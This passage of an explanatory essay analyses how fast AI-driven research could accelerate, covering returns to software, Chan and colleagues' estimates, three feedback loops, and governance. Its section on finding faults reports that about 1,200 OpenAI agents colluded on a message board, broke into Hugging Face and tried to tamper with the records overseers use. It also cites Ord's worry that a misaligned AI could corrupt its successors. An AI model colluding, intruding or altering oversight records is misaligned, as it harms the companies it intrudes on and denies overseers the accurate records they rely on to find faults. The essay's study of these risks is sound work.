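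An average value of r also doesn't show the order of improvements. Suppose half of all past gains came from changes that AI can test in minutes, with an r of 2, and half from changes that take months to test, with an r of 0.6. A laboratory that automates the quick work first would see progress accelerate and might conclude that an intelligence explosion had begun. Progress would slow once the quick gains ran out, and Thorstad would be right despite the early acceleration.

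### How large and how fast

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues used estimates of r to calculate how quickly progress might accelerate after full automation. The paper's 22 authors include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They also include Davidson and Eth, so the paper is not an independent check on Forethought's work. The team averaged Ho and Whitfill's results for three fields of AI and got a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With those values, each doubling of software efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

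The value used for λ, 1.40, is a weak point in the calculation because it is well above the maximum of 1 that Ord's account allows. If λ is 1 and β stays at 1.01, r falls to 0.99 and progress does not accelerate. If β is also lower, so that r is unchanged, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. An error in λ therefore matters more for whether progress accelerates than for when the speed-up arrives.

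Chan and colleagues say the result assumes that r stays at the same level and that no other bottleneck appears. They name several possible bottlenecks. For example, training runs can take three months or more, though a laboratory could partly get round this by repeatedly improving the same model after pretraining. They also accept that r must eventually fall below 1, because software efficiency has physical limits.

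The size of an explosion depends on how far away those limits are. If software could become at most 100 times as efficient, the process Chan and colleagues describe would end after about 16 months, with progress about six times as fast as at the start. Davidson and Houlden tried to estimate the distance to the limit and concluded that a software-driven explosion would probably compress more than three years of AI progress into one, but was less likely to compress ten years into one.

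That estimate rests partly on interviews in which people guessed how much more efficient than the human brain an AI could become. When a reader objected that such inputs were guesses, one author called the estimates of the limits "especially speculative". He agreed that the true uncertainty was far wider than in their simulations, and said this made a really dramatic explosion more likely. A wider range should also make an early halt more likely, unless the extra uncertainty is all on one side.

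None of these calculations shows that the loop is strong today. The writer Ramez Naam doubted that it was in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), where he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat while other measures of AI were still rising. Chan and colleagues agree that the gains from automation have not yet reached the level an explosion requires, but they think newer systems are probably getting close.

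Naam would expect flat results if the loop is weak. The illustration also produces flat results when running efficiency comes first, because tenfold growth in AI labour hardly raises research output while people still do half the work. If Naam is right, research output should stay flat even as AI takes over more kinds of task, but if the automated share has been holding research back, output should rise quickly as that share rises.

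### Software, chip design and chip production

AI could also improve the hardware it runs on. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, distinguish three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI writes better AI programs. In the second, AI designs better chips and better machines for making them. In the third, AI and robots expand production by building more factories and equipment.

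The length of each loop suggests that an AI would improve software first, then chip design, then chip production. Each loop takes longer than the one before, and a new factory takes years to build.

The order of improvements could make take-off start fast and then slow down, as an invented example shows. Suppose software improves 1.5-fold every three months, but only ten such gains are available. Chip designs become twice as good at the end of each year, the number of chips triples at the end of every third year, and all these gains multiply. In the first two and a half years, software improves 58-fold and chip design fourfold, for a total gain of about 230-fold. In the next two and a half years, software doesn't improve, chip design improves eightfold and the number of chips triples, for a total gain of 24-fold. The second period is slower, but still very fast by historical standards.

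If the software loop never gets going, take-off loses its fast early phase and depends on the later loops. Davidson and colleagues expect those loops to start more gradually but think they could also become very fast.

Which loop takes off first also affects who benefits. Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one company or country, because a single laboratory could carry it out. An explosion that needs the whole chip industry would spread across many countries and firms. Yudkowsky's picture of one project pulling ahead therefore fits the software loop best, and Hanson's picture of many interdependent firms fits chip production. Each could be right about a different stage of the same take-off.

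### Time to find and correct faults

A faster loop leaves less time to discover faults before the next generation is trained. If a laboratory needs three months to find a fault and trains a new generation every six months, at most one successor inherits the fault before the laboratory finds it. If a generation takes a week, about 13 successors inherit it. During a three-month safety review, the systems under review fall three months out of date at the present pace of progress. At ten times that pace, they would fall behind by what now takes two and a half years.

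The size of the steps matters as well as their speed. Ord warns that larger jumps between released models take away society's chance to learn from the harm that intermediate systems do. If the laboratory in the illustration improves both parts together, it passes through three intermediate stages, each with about twice the capacity of the last. It has only one intermediate stage, at 5.5, if it improves efficiency first. A system at that stage behaves much like the one at 4.3, so studying it reveals little about the one at 68.

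Ord also warns that one AI with the wrong goals could deliberately corrupt every system that comes after it. Chan and colleagues link this danger to automation, because people who no longer do the research lose the opportunity and the expertise to notice a problem. They cite an incident in July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests separately. Instead, the agents coordinated on an improvised message board, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of their work that people use to find faults.

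Only some defences can speed up along with the danger. In computer security, AI can look for weaknesses and repair them at the same pace, although organisations may be slow to install the repairs. Chan and colleagues contrast this with biology. AI could help design both a virus and a vaccine, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to one patient at a time. The order of advances therefore matters outside the laboratory too, because the danger is greater if AI can help design a virus before developers have safeguards against that use.

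A gradual path gives people more warning only if someone measures the right things. When AI labour grows first, research output is a poor signal because it hardly changes until the automated share rises. An observer who tracked AI labour and the automated share separately could see that a jump was becoming possible. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report such figures, including how they divide spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers. Ho and Whitfill note that without such reports, companies might concentrate on automating their own research, and progress could accelerate before most of the world knew.

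Rules based on hardware would miss much of this. Eth and Davidson point out that most proposals for governing AI would track chips or require safety tests for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. In a software explosion, the computing power that a dangerous system needs would keep falling, so a fixed limit would soon be out of date. Ord mentions other restrictions, such as a monthly speed limit on gains in capability or compulsory pauses when AI reaches certain levels.

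Tadepalli proposes slowing the growth of running efficiency until efficiency returns are no higher than 1, which would rule out a software-driven explosion in his model. At his best estimate, growth would have to slow by only about 6%, but at the top of his interval it would have to slow by 60%.

A limit on efficiency returns also does little to restrain AI labour that already exists. In the illustration, a laboratory with AI labour of 100 could still raise its capacity from 5.5 to 68 without further efficiency gains, just by letting AI take over more tasks. If people kept doing half of the tasks, capacity would stay below 6 however much AI labour the laboratory had.
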